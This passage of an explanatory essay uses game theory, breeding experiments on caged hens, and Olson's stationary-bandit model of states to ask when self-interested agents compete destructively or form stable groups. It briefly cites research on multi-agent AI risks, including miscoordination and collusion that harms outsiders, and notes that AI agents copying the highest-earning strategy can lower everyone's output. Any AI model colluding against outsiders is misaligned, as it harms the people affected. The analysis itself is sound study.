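# Whether independently optimising agents compete destructively or form stable groups

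## The question, and the ideas needed to answer it

When several agents pursue separate objectives and depend on the same resource, they may wear one another down, or they may form a group that manages the resource together. Economists, biologists, political scientists and computer scientists have studied which of these happens. The question arises with as few as three agents. Suppose three farmers draw water from one spring, in a valley with no court, police or landlord. Each can take as much water as a ditch will carry, but if all three do, the spring runs low by midsummer and everyone loses crops. They can guard their ditches and break each other's dams instead of farming, or they can agree on a rota. Two of them can also agree on a rota that leaves out the third, who may then offer one of the pair a better deal. Even a rota that holds may lapse when the farmers die and others take over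 the land. Firms, states and families face versions of the same problem, and some of them outlive every founding member.

### Optimising agents

An optimising agent is a person, animal, organisation or program whose behaviour has been shaped by choice, training or selection to score highly on its own objective. Dowell (2010), in *Tackling the Computational Complexity of Understanding Coalition Formation in Multi-agent Systems*, distinguishes fully cooperative agents, which share a goal and disregard their individual payoffs, from self-interested ones. Software agents that work for rival delivery companies are self-interested: they may pool their deliveries to cut costs, but only on terms that suit their own company. A coalition is a set of agents that act together by agreement, whether it includes everyone or only two out of fifty.

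A farmer who compares two plans and takes the better one optimises by choice. In training, developers run a program many times, score each attempt and adjust the program towards whatever scored well, so it may end up doing the profitable thing without comparing any options. In selection, animals vary, those with some inherited habit leave more offspring, and the habit spreads without anyone comparing or adjusting anything. A language-model agent is an AI system that runs on a large language model and acts over many steps through tools and messages. It combines training and choice, since training shapes it and it can then weigh its options in the situation at hand.

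The difference matters most for threats. A farmer can foresee retaliation and hold back before it happens. A program that cannot look ahead will hold back only if it was penalised for grabbing during training, and selection can favour restraint only where greedy agents have left fewer descendants.

Game theory is the mathematics of situations in which each agent's result depends on what the others do. It applies to all of these agents as long as they behave consistently enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* sets the threshold at satisfying minimal conditions of economic rationality more often than not. An agent more erratic than that maximises something only by accident, and the theory does not apply to it.

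### Four players and a common pot

In a social dilemma each agent does better by not cooperating, yet all do worse if none cooperates. A small game shows the structure. Four players hold 1 unit each. Each decides, without knowing what the others will do, whether to keep the unit or put it into a common pot. An experimenter doubles whatever is in the pot and divides it equally among all four, including those who put nothing in. Experimental economists call this a public goods game. One player's payoff depends on how many of the other three contribute:

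| Others who contribute | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff from contributing | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Payoff from keeping the unit | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 |

Each unit put in the pot becomes 2 units, and the contributor gets a quarter of that back, or 0.5. A player who contributes a unit therefore loses 0.5 whatever the others do, while the other three gain 1.5 between them. Each player ends with 2 if all four contribute and with 1 if none does. A free rider is someone who takes a share of what the group produces without contributing to it. If one player free rides and the other three contribute, the free rider ends with 2.5 and the contributors with 1.5 each.

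A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player could get more by changing only their own strategy. Full contribution is not an equilibrium, because any one player can move from 2 to 2.5 by keeping their unit. When everyone keeps their unit, a player who alone switched to contributing would fall from 1 to 0.5, so this is an equilibrium. It is the only one, since keeping gives a player more than contributing in every column of the table. An equilibrium can still be bad for the group. Here it produces 4 units in total, the lowest of any combination of choices, while full contribution would produce 8.

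The size of the group matters too. David Hume makes this point in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), in a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem*. Two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow they own in common, because each sees that his own failure would end the project. A thousand people cannot, because each looks for a pretext to "lay the whole burden on others". A contributor's return from the pot also falls as the group grows. With two players, a contributor gets the whole unit back, but with four the return is 0.5, and with a thousand it is 0.002.

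In real free riding, unlike in the table, keeping is sometimes the better choice only while enough others contribute. The same encyclopedia entry gives the example of a police service that millions of people pay for. Each of them may be tempted to avoid paying, but if there were no police at all, the same person might gladly pay towards a local vigilante group. In the four-player game, keeping is the better choice whatever the others do, which makes the game a hard test for cooperation.

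### What repetition changes

If the same four players play repeatedly and can all see who contributed in earlier rounds, they are in a repeated game, where a player's actions now can bring reward or punishment later. How much those later consequences matter depends on the discount factor, δ, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much a player values the next round relative to this one. It can represent the player's impatience or the probability that there will be a next round. Experimenters usually set that probability by ending the game at random.

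Suppose each player follows this rule: contribute as long as everyone has always contributed, and after any lapse keep the unit for ever. A player who goes on contributing gets 2 in every round, which is worth 2 + 2δ + 2δ² + …, or 2/(1 − δ). A player who keeps the unit today gets 2.5 now and 1 in every later round, worth 2.5 + δ/(1 − δ). Contributing is at least as good when

2 ≥ 2.5(1 − δ) + δ, that is, when δ ≥ (2.5 − 2)/(2.5 − 1) = 1/3.

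The numerator is what a player gains immediately by cheating. The denominator is the difference between the best single-round payoff and the punishment payoff. A required δ of 1/3 is low because, if δ is the chance of another round, the game lasts only 1.5 rounds on average.

The threat is also credible. Once everyone has stopped contributing, no player gains by starting again alone, so no punisher has a reason to abandon the punishment. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, credit this design to the economist James Friedman. Its weakness is that the three players who never cheated drop to 1 along with the cheat, and a single mistake ends cooperation for good. Milder punishment can work if the players are somewhat more patient. In this game, one round of keeping followed by a return to full contribution deters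 cheating whenever δ is at least 1/2.

The argument fails if players know which round is the last. Nobody can punish what happens in the final round, so everyone keeps. Nothing done in the second-to-last round can then affect the final one, so everyone keeps there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Fudenberg and Maskin note that people still often cooperate in long games with a fixed end. One explanation they discuss is that players are unsure what their opponents are like. If there is even a small chance that an opponent will retaliate even when it leaves them worse off, a player can do better by cooperating until near the end.

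Repetition permits cooperation without guaranteeing it. However patient the players are, it is still an equilibrium for everyone to contribute nothing in every round, and there are a great many other equilibria. The folk theorem in economics is that, with patient enough players, almost any feasible set of average payoffs can arise in equilibrium, provided each player gets more than the minimum the others could hold that player to. (Fudenberg and Maskin add a technical condition for games with more than two players.) In the pot game that minimum is 1. So three players can contribute forever while the fourth exploits them by never contributing. The contributors get 1.5 a round, more than the 1 they would get if the arrangement collapsed, and a contributor who stopped would gain only 0.5 before the collapse. If δ is at least 1/2, none of the three has a reason to stop.

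Laboratory behaviour fits this loose picture. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) pooled 157,170 choices by 2,415 people from 15 papers on the prisoner's dilemma, the two-player form of the social dilemma. It estimated behaviour for a version whose payoffs, after rescaling, match the 2.5, 2, 1 and 0.5 of the pot game, so its threshold is also 1/3. Among players in their fifteenth repeated game, the estimated share who cooperate in the opening round is 20% when the chance of another round is about 0.1, 50% when it is 0.5, and 81% when it is about 0.9. In their first repeated game, the same three shares range only from 49% to 62%, so people seem to learn from experience how much repetition matters. But even at 0.5, well above the threshold, half of the experienced players still defect. The paper finds high cooperation only where cooperating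 is still a good choice for a player who is unsure what the other will do. That is presumably harder to arrange with four players, since one player's doubt can be enough to prevent cooperation.

### Groups that nobody gains by leaving

In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing their choice alone. The farmers also have to worry about two neighbours changing their choices together. A group is stable if no member or coalition of members would gain by leaving.

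The usual test of stability is the core, the set of ways to divide a group's gains that give no coalition a reason to break away. *The Core* (Narahari, 2012) defines it using a number v(C) for each coalition C, the amount its members could obtain on their own. A division is in the core if all the shares add up to what the whole group can obtain and the shares of each coalition C's members add up to at least v(C).

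Sometimes no division passes. Suppose Anna, Ben and Carla divide 100 by majority vote, so any two of them can take the whole sum. If they start with equal shares of 33⅓, Anna and Ben can outvote Carla and take 50 each. Carla can then offer Anna 60 and keep 40, leaving Ben with nothing. Ben can respond by offering Carla 50, and the bidding can continue indefinitely. For a division to survive, each pair would already need to hold at least 100. Adding up the three pairs counts every player twice, so the three shares would have to total at least 150. Only 100 is available, so the core is empty.

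Groups do better when they produce something together that their parts cannot. In an example from Airiau's *Lecture notes on Coalitional Games*, the three possible pairs can earn 90, 80 and 70, and all three players together can earn 120. The only division in the core is 50, 40 and 30. If the full group earned 119, no division would be in the core, and if it earned 130, many would be. When three players earn nothing alone, some division is in the core only if the full group earns at least half the sum of what the pairs can earn, and at least as much as the best pair.

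A group can also hold together because its members would lose something by leaving. Airiau describes a relaxed form of the core in which a coalition breaks away only if it gains more than some fixed amount. In the division of 100, the equal split survives if that amount is at least 33⅓, because a pair already holds 66⅔ and can gain only 33⅓ by taking everything. Narahari adds that a group may stay together even when the core is empty. Members may have signed agreements that they cannot break without everyone's consent, or they may turn down a better offer because they fear ending up with less in the next round of bargaining.

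Free riding raises a further problem for the standard theory, which assumes that what a coalition can earn does not depend on what everyone else does. Dowell warns that assumptions of cooperative game theory often fail in practice, and this one fails in the pot game. Suppose one of four contributors withdraws. If the other three keep contributing and cannot exclude the leaver from the benefits, the leaver gets 2.5 and is better off. If they exclude the leaver or stop contributing themselves, the leaver gets 1 and is worse off. Whether the group of four is stable therefore depends on whether its members can exclude or punish someone who leaves.

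Checking every possible breakaway in a large group is also impractical. Thirty members can form more than a billion coalitions, and Airiau notes that testing whether a division is in the core is computationally hard in general. Evidence from real groups mostly concerns members who left or tried to leave, and how they fared.

### Groups that outlast their members

Stability concerns a group's current members. Persistence is the group's survival as the same group while its members are replaced. A group can have either property without the other. Three old friends may run a shop on terms that none of them would give up, but the shop may close when the last of them dies. A conscript army may keep its name and rules for two centuries even though most of its soldiers at any moment would rather be at home.

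Two measures make persistence comparable between cases. The half-life of a kind of group is the time it takes for half of the groups that started together to end. The death rate by age is the share of groups reaching a given age that end within the following year. If 100 groups start in the same year and a tenth of the survivors end each year, 53 remain after six years and 48 after seven, so the half-life is a little under seven years. A half-life has to be judged against how long members stay, because seven years is long for a group whose members typically leave after two but short for one whose members stay for life.

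The death rate by age shows how a group's risk of ending changes as it gets older, which the half-life does not. If the rate stays level, a group that has lasted fifty years is no safer than a new one. If it falls, older groups may have learned something, or built up rules and reserves that protect them. The rate can also fall simply because fragile groups tend to end sooner, leaving a larger share of solid ones. Suppose half of all new groups are fragile and have a 20% chance of ending each year, while the other half are solid and have a 2% chance. The overall death rate is 11% in the first year and about 4% after ten years, although no individual group has become safer.

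Both measures also depend on what counts as the end of a group. A merger, a change of name or a change of rulers can be counted as an end or as an event in the group's continuing history, and two researchers who decide differently will get different half-lives from the same records.

### Rivalry, waste and harm to outsiders

Destructive competition is rivalry that uses up or damages the value at stake. Two farmers who each spend 4 on guards to win a field worth 10 gain only 2 between them, whoever wins. Economists call this a contest, a struggle in which each side spends resources to raise its chance of taking a prize.

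Competition between sellers can look just as harsh to the sellers but raise the combined gain of buyers and sellers. Suppose ten buyers want one loaf each and value it at 10, 9, 8 and so on down to 1, and a loaf costs 2 to bake. A single baker does best at a price of 6 (a price of 7 yields the same profit). Five buyers pay it, the baker earns 20, and the loaves are worth 10 more to the buyers in total than they paid. If a second baker opens and the price falls to 3, eight buyers are served, the bakers earn 8 between them, and the buyers gain 28. The competition would look ruinous if we counted only profits, which fall by more than half, but the combined gain rises from 30 to 36.

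In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) sort the ways groups of AI agents can fail into three categories, which apply equally well to people and animals. Miscoordination is failure among agents that want the same thing. In one experiment, they trained one copy of a language model on American driving rules, under which cars pull to the right for an ambulance, and another on Indian rules, under which they pull to the left. Together the two failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the special training.

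They use "conflict" to mean any outcome, among agents whose objectives partly agree and partly clash, that could have been better for someone without being worse for anyone else. Lawsuits and wars qualify, as does the outcome where all four players keep their units. The outcome with a lone free rider does not, because moving to full contribution would leave the free rider 0.5 worse off. It still wastes 1 of the 8 available units, a loss that shows up when totals are compared.

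Collusion is cooperation that outsiders have good reason not to want. The two bakers could agree to charge 6 and earn 10 each a day. A baker who broke the agreement by charging 5 would sell six loaves and earn 18 that day, but only 4 a day afterwards, once the price fell back to 3. By the same calculation as for the pot, the agreement holds if δ is at least (18 − 10)/(18 − 4), or about 0.57. Patient bakers can therefore form a lasting group, though their customers lose 18 a day, more than the 12 the bakers gain together. A group can be stable because it harms outsiders, if its gains come from that harm.

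We can then ask three questions about any case, whether the agents are people, animals or programs. How far does the total value, including value to outsiders, fall short of the best the agents could have reached? Would any member or coalition gain by leaving, given how the remaining members would respond? Does the group continue as the same group after newcomers have replaced every founder?

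## Caged hens bred for their own egg-laying

Laying hens kept several to a cage compete for feed and space, and some peck their cage mates to death. The hens make no agreements, and the threat of retaliation plays no part in the breeding experiments on them. A breeder decides which birds reproduce, and can select either individual hens or whole cages.

*Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages* (1996) describes a line of White Leghorns that William Muir, a poultry geneticist at Purdue University, started in 1982. He used group selection, which keeps or discards whole groups according to how the group performs. He caged the daughters of each cock together, left their beaks untrimmed, and bred from either the whole family or none of it. For comparison, he kept an unselected line in one-bird cages, where no hen could peck another.

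| Selected line, over one year | Generation 2 | Generation 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Hens that died | 68% | 8.8% |
| Average days survived | 169 | 348 |
| Eggs per hen per day | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| Eggs per hen placed in the cage | 91 | 237 |

In generation 6, 9.1% of the unselected hens in single cages died, about the same share as among the selected hens in shared cages. Most of the improvement in survival came by the third generation. Survival time doubled while the laying rate rose by less than a third, so most of the extra eggs came from hens living longer. Cages of generation 2 hens produced about 60% fewer eggs than cages of the same line later did.

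That figure is rough, because conditions may have changed between generations. Ellen, Rodenburg and colleagues (2014) point out in *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare* that cannibalism is very sensitive to light, crowding and climate. A control line in single cages cannot reveal such changes. A side-by-side comparison in the seventh generation is better evidence. In shared cages, the selected hens had better plumage than both unselected and commercial hens, at about the same body weight.

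### The best hen in each cage

The experiment became famous through a more dramatic version. In his introduction to *When the Strong Outbreed the Weak* (Prosocial World, 2016), an interview with Muir, the evolutionary biologist David Sloan Wilson describes two parallel experiments. In one, Muir bred from the most productive hen in each cage, which produced birds so aggressive that only three of the nine in one cage were still alive. In the other, he bred from all the hens in the best cages, and egg production rose by 160%. Heffernan's TED talk *Forget the Pecking Order at Work* (2015) called the first strain "superchickens" and drew a lesson for offices.

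The second half of the story is accurate, since going from 91 eggs to 237 is a rise of 160%. The first half does not match the papers. Muir's abstract describes one selected line and one unselected line. Craig and Muir (1996), a companion paper also called *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*, compared three stocks: the selected line, the unselected line it came from, and a commercial strain. None descended from the best hen in each cage. Muir says in the interview that such a line would have been hard to breed because nobody could tell which hen in a shared cage had laid which egg, so the egg companies tested their birds one to a cage.

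Muir also recalls that a company whose birds he used for the demonstration was outraged because he had kept them in full light with their beaks intact. National Geographic's *The problem with superchickens* (2022) quotes him describing a typical cage in which four of twelve hens survived, and Craig and Muir also put twelve hens in each cage. So the cages where most hens died probably held commercial hens, which breeders had selected on laying records from single-bird cages.

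Muir has since described the work differently. *Multilevel selection with kin and non-kin groups, experimental results with Japanese quail* (Muir, Bijma and Schinckel, 2013) states that the hen experiments "directly compared" individual and group selection from the same base population, and that individual selection made survival worse. That description is hard to reconcile with a comparison in which only one of the two selected stocks came from the control line. A commercial strain has different ancestry from Muir's line and many years of breeding for other traits, so its deaths are weak evidence about individual selection. Better evidence comes from quail and beetles.

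### Direct and social effects

Breeding from good layers can still produce hens that reduce their cage mates' output, and a model that the geneticist Griffing published in 1967 shows when. A hen's direct effect, D, is the effect of her genes on her own output. Her social effect, S, is their effect on the output of each cage mate, and it is negative if she pecks them or takes their feed. In a cage of n hens, the inherited part of a hen's output is her own D plus the S of each of the other n − 1 birds. Her own S affects only her cage mates' output, so her total effect on the cage's output is T = D + (n − 1)S.

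The textbook chapter *Associative Effects* gives an example with four unrelated animals, from a population whose average output is 20:

| Animal | D | S | T | Own output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | −4 | −3 | 33 |
| 2 | 5 | −1 | 2 | 26 |
| 3 | −6 | 2 | 0 | 12 |
| 4 | −8 | 3 | 1 | 9 |

Animal 1 produces the most but lowers the combined production of the other three by 12. If a breeder mates the two top producers, 1 and 2, their offspring average 19.5, which is less than the population produces now. The offspring of the two worst producers average 20.5. The best pair is 2 and 4, the animals with the highest total effects, whose offspring average 21.5.

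In a whole population, the result depends on how much D and S vary and on whether they vary together. The covariance of D and S is negative when productive birds tend to harm their neighbours. If cage mates are unrelated and the breeder picks birds on their own output, average output changes in proportion to

Var(D) + (n − 1)·Cov(D, S).

A negative covariance can make the whole expression negative, especially in a large cage. If the breeder instead picks whole cages on their combined output, the average changes in proportion to

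Var(T) = Var(D) + 2(n − 1)·Cov(D, S) + (n − 1)²·Var(S).

A variance cannot be negative, so selecting whole cages cannot lower expected output. *Multilevel selection 1* (Bijma, Muir and van Arendonk, 2007) extended the theory to every mixture of individual and group selection, and to cages of related hens.

For example, in a cage of four hens with a direct variance of 1, a social variance of 0.5 and a covariance of −0.5, individual selection gives 1 + 3 × (−0.5) = −0.5, and group selection gives 1 + 6 × (−0.5) + 9 × 0.5 = 2.5. The rates of change also depend on how widely the birds or cages differ in output. If all differences are inherited and the chosen parents or cages are one standard deviation above the average, one generation of individual selection lowers average output by 0.32, and one of group selection raises it by 0.79.

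Testing hens in single cages does not avoid the problem, because a lone hen's record depends on her D and not on her S. Selecting on it yields the same −0.5, though D may not be quite the same trait in a single cage, where a hen does not have to withstand pecking. The egg companies' method could therefore go wrong in much the same way as the method in the popular story.

### Quail, beetles and more hens

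Japanese quail also fight and cannibalise one another. A breeder selecting them for body weight can weigh each bird, which avoids the problem of unidentified eggs. In a later experiment, Muir kept quail 16 to a cage and selected one line on estimated total effects and another on direct effects alone. Ellen and colleagues report that after six generations the first line was significantly heavier and the second was slightly lighter, though the second line's decrease could be due to chance. *Interaction of direct and social genetic effects with feeding regime*, a paper on rabbits that reviews the quail work, reports that deaths in the second line rose by 0.32 per hatch.

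Muir's first estimates for these quail implied a steep decline under individual selection. With a direct variance of 33.7 and a covariance of −5.5, the formula gives 33.7 + 15 × (−5.5) = −48.8. Muir and colleagues later judged that shared cage conditions had distorted these estimates, and adjusted them to 24.6 and −1.2. The formula then gives 6.6, a slight gain. The adjusted social variance was only 1.04, but each bird affects 15 others, so it adds 15² × 1.04 = 234 to the variance of total effects. On these figures, individual selection misses nearly all of the available improvement.

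The same paper reports an experiment on quail that varied only which birds shared a cage. The researchers ranked the birds by a standard breeding method that uses relatives' records. The method gave some credit for the whole cage's performance when half-siblings shared a cage, but none when cage mates were unrelated. Over 18 overlapping rounds of breeding, the birds' weight rose by 1.30 grams a round in the family cages. In the mixed cages it rose by 0.13 grams, which is indistinguishable from zero. In the later rounds, fighting and cannibalism killed 6.6% of the birds in family cages and 8.5% in mixed cages.

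Selection did have the opposite of its intended effect in flour beetles. When the biologist Michael Wade selected individuals for larger population size, the next generation's population was smaller.

Ellen and colleagues also tried to breed against cannibalism at a commercial egg-breeding company. For six generations they kept the candidate parents in single cages and chose among them by how long their relatives survived in family cages. They bred a high-survival and a low-survival line, and in the three generations where they could compare the two, the high line lived 26 to 29 days longer. Compared with unselected hens, the high line lived 13 days longer in generation 1, 12 days less in generation 5 and 19 days longer in generation 6. Muir's hens had gained 179 days. The gains here were smaller partly because the company had to mate its birds before most of the survival records were in,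 which made the selection weak.

Hens that survive well do not always harm their cage mates. Ellen and colleagues calculated the effect of one generation of equally strict individual or group selection on hens housed with unrelated cage mates. In a crossbred population, individual selection would shorten survival by 8.1 days and group selection would lengthen it by 10.5. In a purebred population, where the covariance was positive, individual selection would lengthen survival by 9.7 days and group selection by 9.6.

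### Whether kinship explains the result

The hens that shared a cage in Muir's experiment were half-sisters, which is the main objection to treating his result as evidence for group selection. A gene that makes a hen peck less may leave her with less feed, but it spares half-sisters that may carry the same gene, so it can spread through them. Biologists call this kin selection, and under Hamilton's rule it occurs when the benefit to relatives, weighted by how closely related they are, exceeds the cost to the individual.

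The model shows how much kinship can do. Let r be the relatedness of cage mates, which is 1/4 for half-sisters, 1/2 for full sisters and 1 for clones. Individual selection then changes output in proportion to

r·Var(T) + (1 − r)·[Var(D) + (n − 1)·Cov(D, S)].

For the cage of four, this comes to 3r − 0.5, which is positive whenever r is above 1/6. Half-sisters have an r of 0.25, which gives a value of 0.25. Caging half-sisters together would therefore have turned the decline into a gain, even if the breeder had kept selecting individual hens.

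Group selection can work without relatives, but relatives speed it up. Wade selected whole groups of flour beetles that he had formed at random, and was able to raise or lower their population size. In the crossbred hens, the predicted gain from group selection rises from 10.5 days with unrelated cage mates to 17.5 days with half-sisters. Muir says in the interview that group selection with randomly formed groups "does not work very well", but that at least things do not get worse.

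Many biologists would say the two explanations are compatible. *Associative Effects* treats kin selection and group selection as forms of the same general process, and Goodnight (2005), in *Multilevel selection*, argues that Hamilton's rule combines group selection, individual selection and heritability. On that view, calling Muir's result kin selection doesn't overturn it. The hens' relatedness does limit what we can infer from how quickly he succeeded, because groups of unrelated hens would probably have improved more slowly.

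Aarssen (2008), in *Group-Selection for 'Goodness'?*, accepts that the cages became more productive but doubts that the hens became cooperative. He proposes that selection filled the cages with submissive "crumb-collectors", which live on what a few aggressive hens leave behind. Either this or a general decline in pecking would raise a cage's output. The selected birds had near-perfect plumage and few deaths, which fits a general decline better, although a cage with very few fighters might look much the same.

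The difference would matter more if outsiders could join the group. Muir recalls that a pig-breeding company, Newsham Hybrids, used group selection and saw rapid improvements in welfare. New owners then dropped the lines because unselected pigs beat up the selected ones when the two were mixed. This suggests that a peaceful group is vulnerable to an aggressive newcomer, and Muir kept newcomers out of his hen experiments. The caged hens also could not leave, so the experiments do not test whether a member would gain by leaving.

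Muir's line stayed productive even though new hens replaced all the old ones in every generation, because daughters inherited their mothers' restraint and he kept discarding the worst cages. Only the line persisted, since no cage group outlived its members. But breeding from whole families leaves the line with few ancestors and leads to inbreeding over time. Muir and colleagues write that classic group selection "is not sustainable for the very reason it works".

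Rewarding individuals who succeed at their neighbours' expense can therefore lower everyone's output. The same can happen when success spreads by copying instead of breeding, as when AI agents imitate whichever strategy has earned the most. When Muir rewarded whole cages instead of individual hens, a hen that laid more by injuring her cage mates no longer had an advantage, because their lost eggs counted against her too.

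## States: from raiding to taxing

Thomas Hobbes argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that people who live near each other without a ruler will fight. They have nobody to remove the worst groups and keep aggressive strangers out, as Muir did with his cages. Hobbes starts from the premise that people are roughly equal, because even the weakest can kill the strongest by stealth or by joining forces with others. Nobody is therefore safe, and even the weakest can hope to take what they want. When two people want the same thing and cannot both have it, they become enemies.

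On this account, people fight for gain, safety and reputation. Safety gives even those who would happily stay at home a reason to fight. A farmer who wants only his own field cannot tell which neighbours want only theirs, so his most reasonable defence is to overpower them before they can threaten him. People fight for reputation over things as small as a word or a smile, because hurting one person who shows contempt teaches others to show respect.

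Hobbes defines war as any period when people are known to be ready to fight, even if no one is fighting. Nobody farms, builds or trades much when someone stronger may take what they produce. Promises of peace help little, since Hobbes thought people keep promises because they fear the consequences of breaking them, and people with no common power over them have little to fear.

### What a standoff costs

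The contest described earlier puts numbers on this. Suppose n equal rivals spend effort on a prize worth V, and each one's chance of winning equals their share of the total effort. A rival who spends x while the others spend Y between them can expect to gain

Vx/(x + Y) − x.

It pays to keep adding effort until one more unit adds only one unit to the expected prize, which happens when VY/(x + Y)² = 1. If everyone spends the same, Y is (n − 1)x. Each rival then spends V(n − 1)/n², and together they spend V(n − 1)/n. For a prize of 100:

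| Rivals | Each spends | Total spent | Each gains on average | Each would gain from a peaceful split | δ needed for peace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 50 | 25 | 50 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 22.2 | 66.7 | 11.1 | 33.3 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 9 | 90 | 1 | 10 | 0.91 |

Ten rivals use up nine tenths of the prize they are fighting over. *Asymmetric Contests with General Technologies* (Cornes and Hartley, 2001) shows that even when the rivals are unequal, total spending approaches the value of the prize in large contests, provided that each contestant's extra effort has diminishing and bounded returns.

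The last column applies the reasoning about repeated games. Suppose the rivals agree to divide the prize equally every year without arming, and any attack returns them to the contest permanently. An attacker who catches the others unarmed takes almost the whole prize for almost no effort, but averages only V/n² a year after that. The peace holds if δ is at least n/(n + 1). Two rivals can reach that threshold if they are fairly sure of meeting again, but a thousand would need a δ of 0.999.

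Small groups seem able to keep order without a ruler. The economist Mancur Olson writes in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993) that hunter-gatherer bands, usually of 50 to 100 people in a few families, normally keep order by agreement, and that many of the simplest societies have no chief. They also have little reason to conquer one another, because a captive forager produces hardly more than he eats. If Olson is right about small bands, Hobbes chose poor examples when he cited the peoples of "many places of America" as living in a war of all against all, which he admitted had never prevailed over the whole world.

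### When a standoff breaks down

Hirshleifer (1995), in *Anarchy and Its Breakdown*, defines anarchy as a system in which people seize and defend resources without regulation from above, each dividing their effort between producing and fighting. Such a system can last only if extra fighting effort brings strongly diminishing returns and everyone's income stays above what they need to survive.

Because winners can reinvest, the returns to fighting affect whether one rival comes to dominate. Suppose two rivals divide the prize each year in proportion to their efforts raised to a power m, which thick walls keep low and better siege guns raise. Each puts the same fraction of its winnings into the next year's fight, and one starts with twice the other's effort. If m is 1/2, the stronger rival's effort falls to 1.41 times the other's the following year and 1.19 times the year after, and the two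 move towards equality. If m is 2, the ratio grows to 4 and then to 16, and the stronger rival soon dominates.

The survival minimum limits how many rivals a territory can hold. If each needs 5 to live, a prize of 100 can support four rivals, who gain 6.25 each, but not five, who would gain 4. Hirshleifer writes that when anarchy fails, it may turn into a hierarchy or dissolve into "amorphy", in which people stop holding territory and instead consume whatever they come across, as fish do in the open sea.

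Hobbes's conclusion also depends on what happens to someone who does not arm. In the contest above, an unarmed rival loses everything to even the smallest force. *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, an earlier paper by Hirshleifer, considers contests in which success depends on the difference between the two sides' efforts, so an unarmed side still has some chance. Suppose an attack costing 10 raises the attacker's chance of winning a prize of 100 from 50% to 55%. The attack gains 5 on average, which is less than it costs, so both sides may stay unarmed even without a ruler. *A Typology of Military Conflict Based on the Hirshleifer Contest* (Ewerhart, 2021) shows that this game has a single equilibrium, which can be peace, submission, insurgency or war. Equality and the lack of a common power therefore lead to fighting only if it is also profitable to attack someone who is unarmed.

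### Raiders who settle

Farming feeds populations too large to keep order by agreement. Each person would leave the work of keeping order to the others, as in Hume's example of the meadow. Olson claims that no one has found a large society that obtained order through an agreement among its members.

Olson came across another explanation while reading about China in the 1920s. The warlord Feng Yu-hsiang taxed his territory heavily, but he also suppressed bandits and defeated the army of a roving bandit known as White Wolf. Most of the people he taxed apparently much preferred him to the bandits. Olson used the term "stationary bandit" for a ruler like this, who robs the same people every year and stops others from robbing them.

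Suppose a valley's farmers produce 100 a year when nobody takes anything, and 100(1 − t) when they expect to lose a share t. A raider who will not return takes everything he finds. Farmers who expect such raids have no reason to plant, and there is soon little left to steal. A ruler who stays and taxes a share t collects 100t(1 − t) a year, and he collects the most when t is 0.5. Output is then 50, half of what the valley could produce, but the ruler and the farmers each get 25, which is more than they got under raiding.

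A secure ruler also gains from paying for order, because he receives half of any increase in the harvest. If he spends 5 on guards and the harvest rises from 50 to 70, he collects 10 more and the farmers keep 10 more. But he won't spend 5 on a canal that raises the harvest by 8, because he would get back only 4, even though the valley would gain 3 overall. He stops spending where the last unit spent raises the harvest by 2, the reciprocal of his share.

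A ruling group that also farms would tax less, because it loses part of its own harvest when output falls. In this example, a group that produces a third of the output and keeps all the tax does best at a rate of 25%. A group that produces half or more does best by taking no tax for itself. Olson uses this reasoning to explain why a democratic majority would take less than an autocrat. He warns that it does not extend to narrow interest groups. A lobby whose members earn 1% of a country's income has reason to stop only when each dollar it gains costs society a hundred dollars.

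Rulers still compete with one another. Hobbes described kings as being like gladiators, with weapons pointed at each other, but thought this less miserable than war between individuals because the kings' subjects could go on working. The contest model also predicts that fewer rivals spend less on fighting. Two kings who fight over a territory worth 100 spend 50 in total, while ten local lords would spend 90.

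A ruler has reason to tax rather than seize only if he expects to stay in power. Suppose farmers have grown a harvest of 50, expecting to hand over half. If the ruler seizes all of it, he gets 50 once, because the farmers will plant nothing in later years. Taxing brings in 25/(1 − δ) over time, which is more than 50 only if δ is above 1/2. A ruler who thinks he will probably have lost power by next year therefore takes everything. Olson extends this to any asset worth more than the tax it would yield during the ruler's remaining time in power, and adds that such rulers also repudiate debts and print money. Subjects therefore have reason to wish a king a long life. Hereditary succession can also help them, even though a king's son is almost never the most talented candidate, because a king who cares about his heir has a reason to look further ahead.

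In *Are stationary bandits better?* (Marginal Revolution, 2006), the economist Tyler Cowen doubts that real dictators maximise profit, citing Stalin and Mao. Olson allows for rulers who want armies, prestige and larger domains, but he treats these as ways of spending revenue. A ruler who cares more about remaking society than about revenue may ruin the harvest even if he expects to rule for decades. Olson's model predicts restraint only from rulers whose goals depend on what their subjects produce.

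### Taxing and pillaging in eastern Congo

Armed groups in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo have had to choose between raiding and taxing. The government lost control of large areas in the 1990s, and militias, foreign-led rebels and units of the national army ran protection rackets. In *On the Origins of the State*, Sánchez de la Sierra (2020) studied how they responded to two price rises. In 2000, demand linked to a new PlayStation console pushed the price of coltan, an ore used in electronics, from $90 to $590 a kilogram before it collapsed at the end of the year. The price of gold began rising after 2006 and by 2012 had reached up to six times its earlier level.

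Miners can hide gold more easily than coltan. A coltan miner may produce 50 kilograms a day, which porters have to carry out in heavy sacks past anyone who blocks the path. A gold miner finds between a tenth of a gram and ten grams, and can swallow it.

The 2018 manuscript of the article covers 239 villages and their 411 mining sites from 1995 to 2013. Surveyors spent a week in each village, reconstructing its history with local specialists and interviewing households in private. Armed groups can affect local prices, so the analysis uses US prices. The table shows, in percentage points, how much a doubling of the price raised the chance that an armed group controlled a place by force or provided security there in a given year. The figures are converted from estimates based on the logarithm of the price.

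| | Coltan, at the mine | Coltan, in the village | Gold, at the mine | Gold, in the village |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armed group in control | 5 | no clear effect | no clear effect | 8 |
| Armed group provides security | 4 | no clear effect | no clear effect | 10 |

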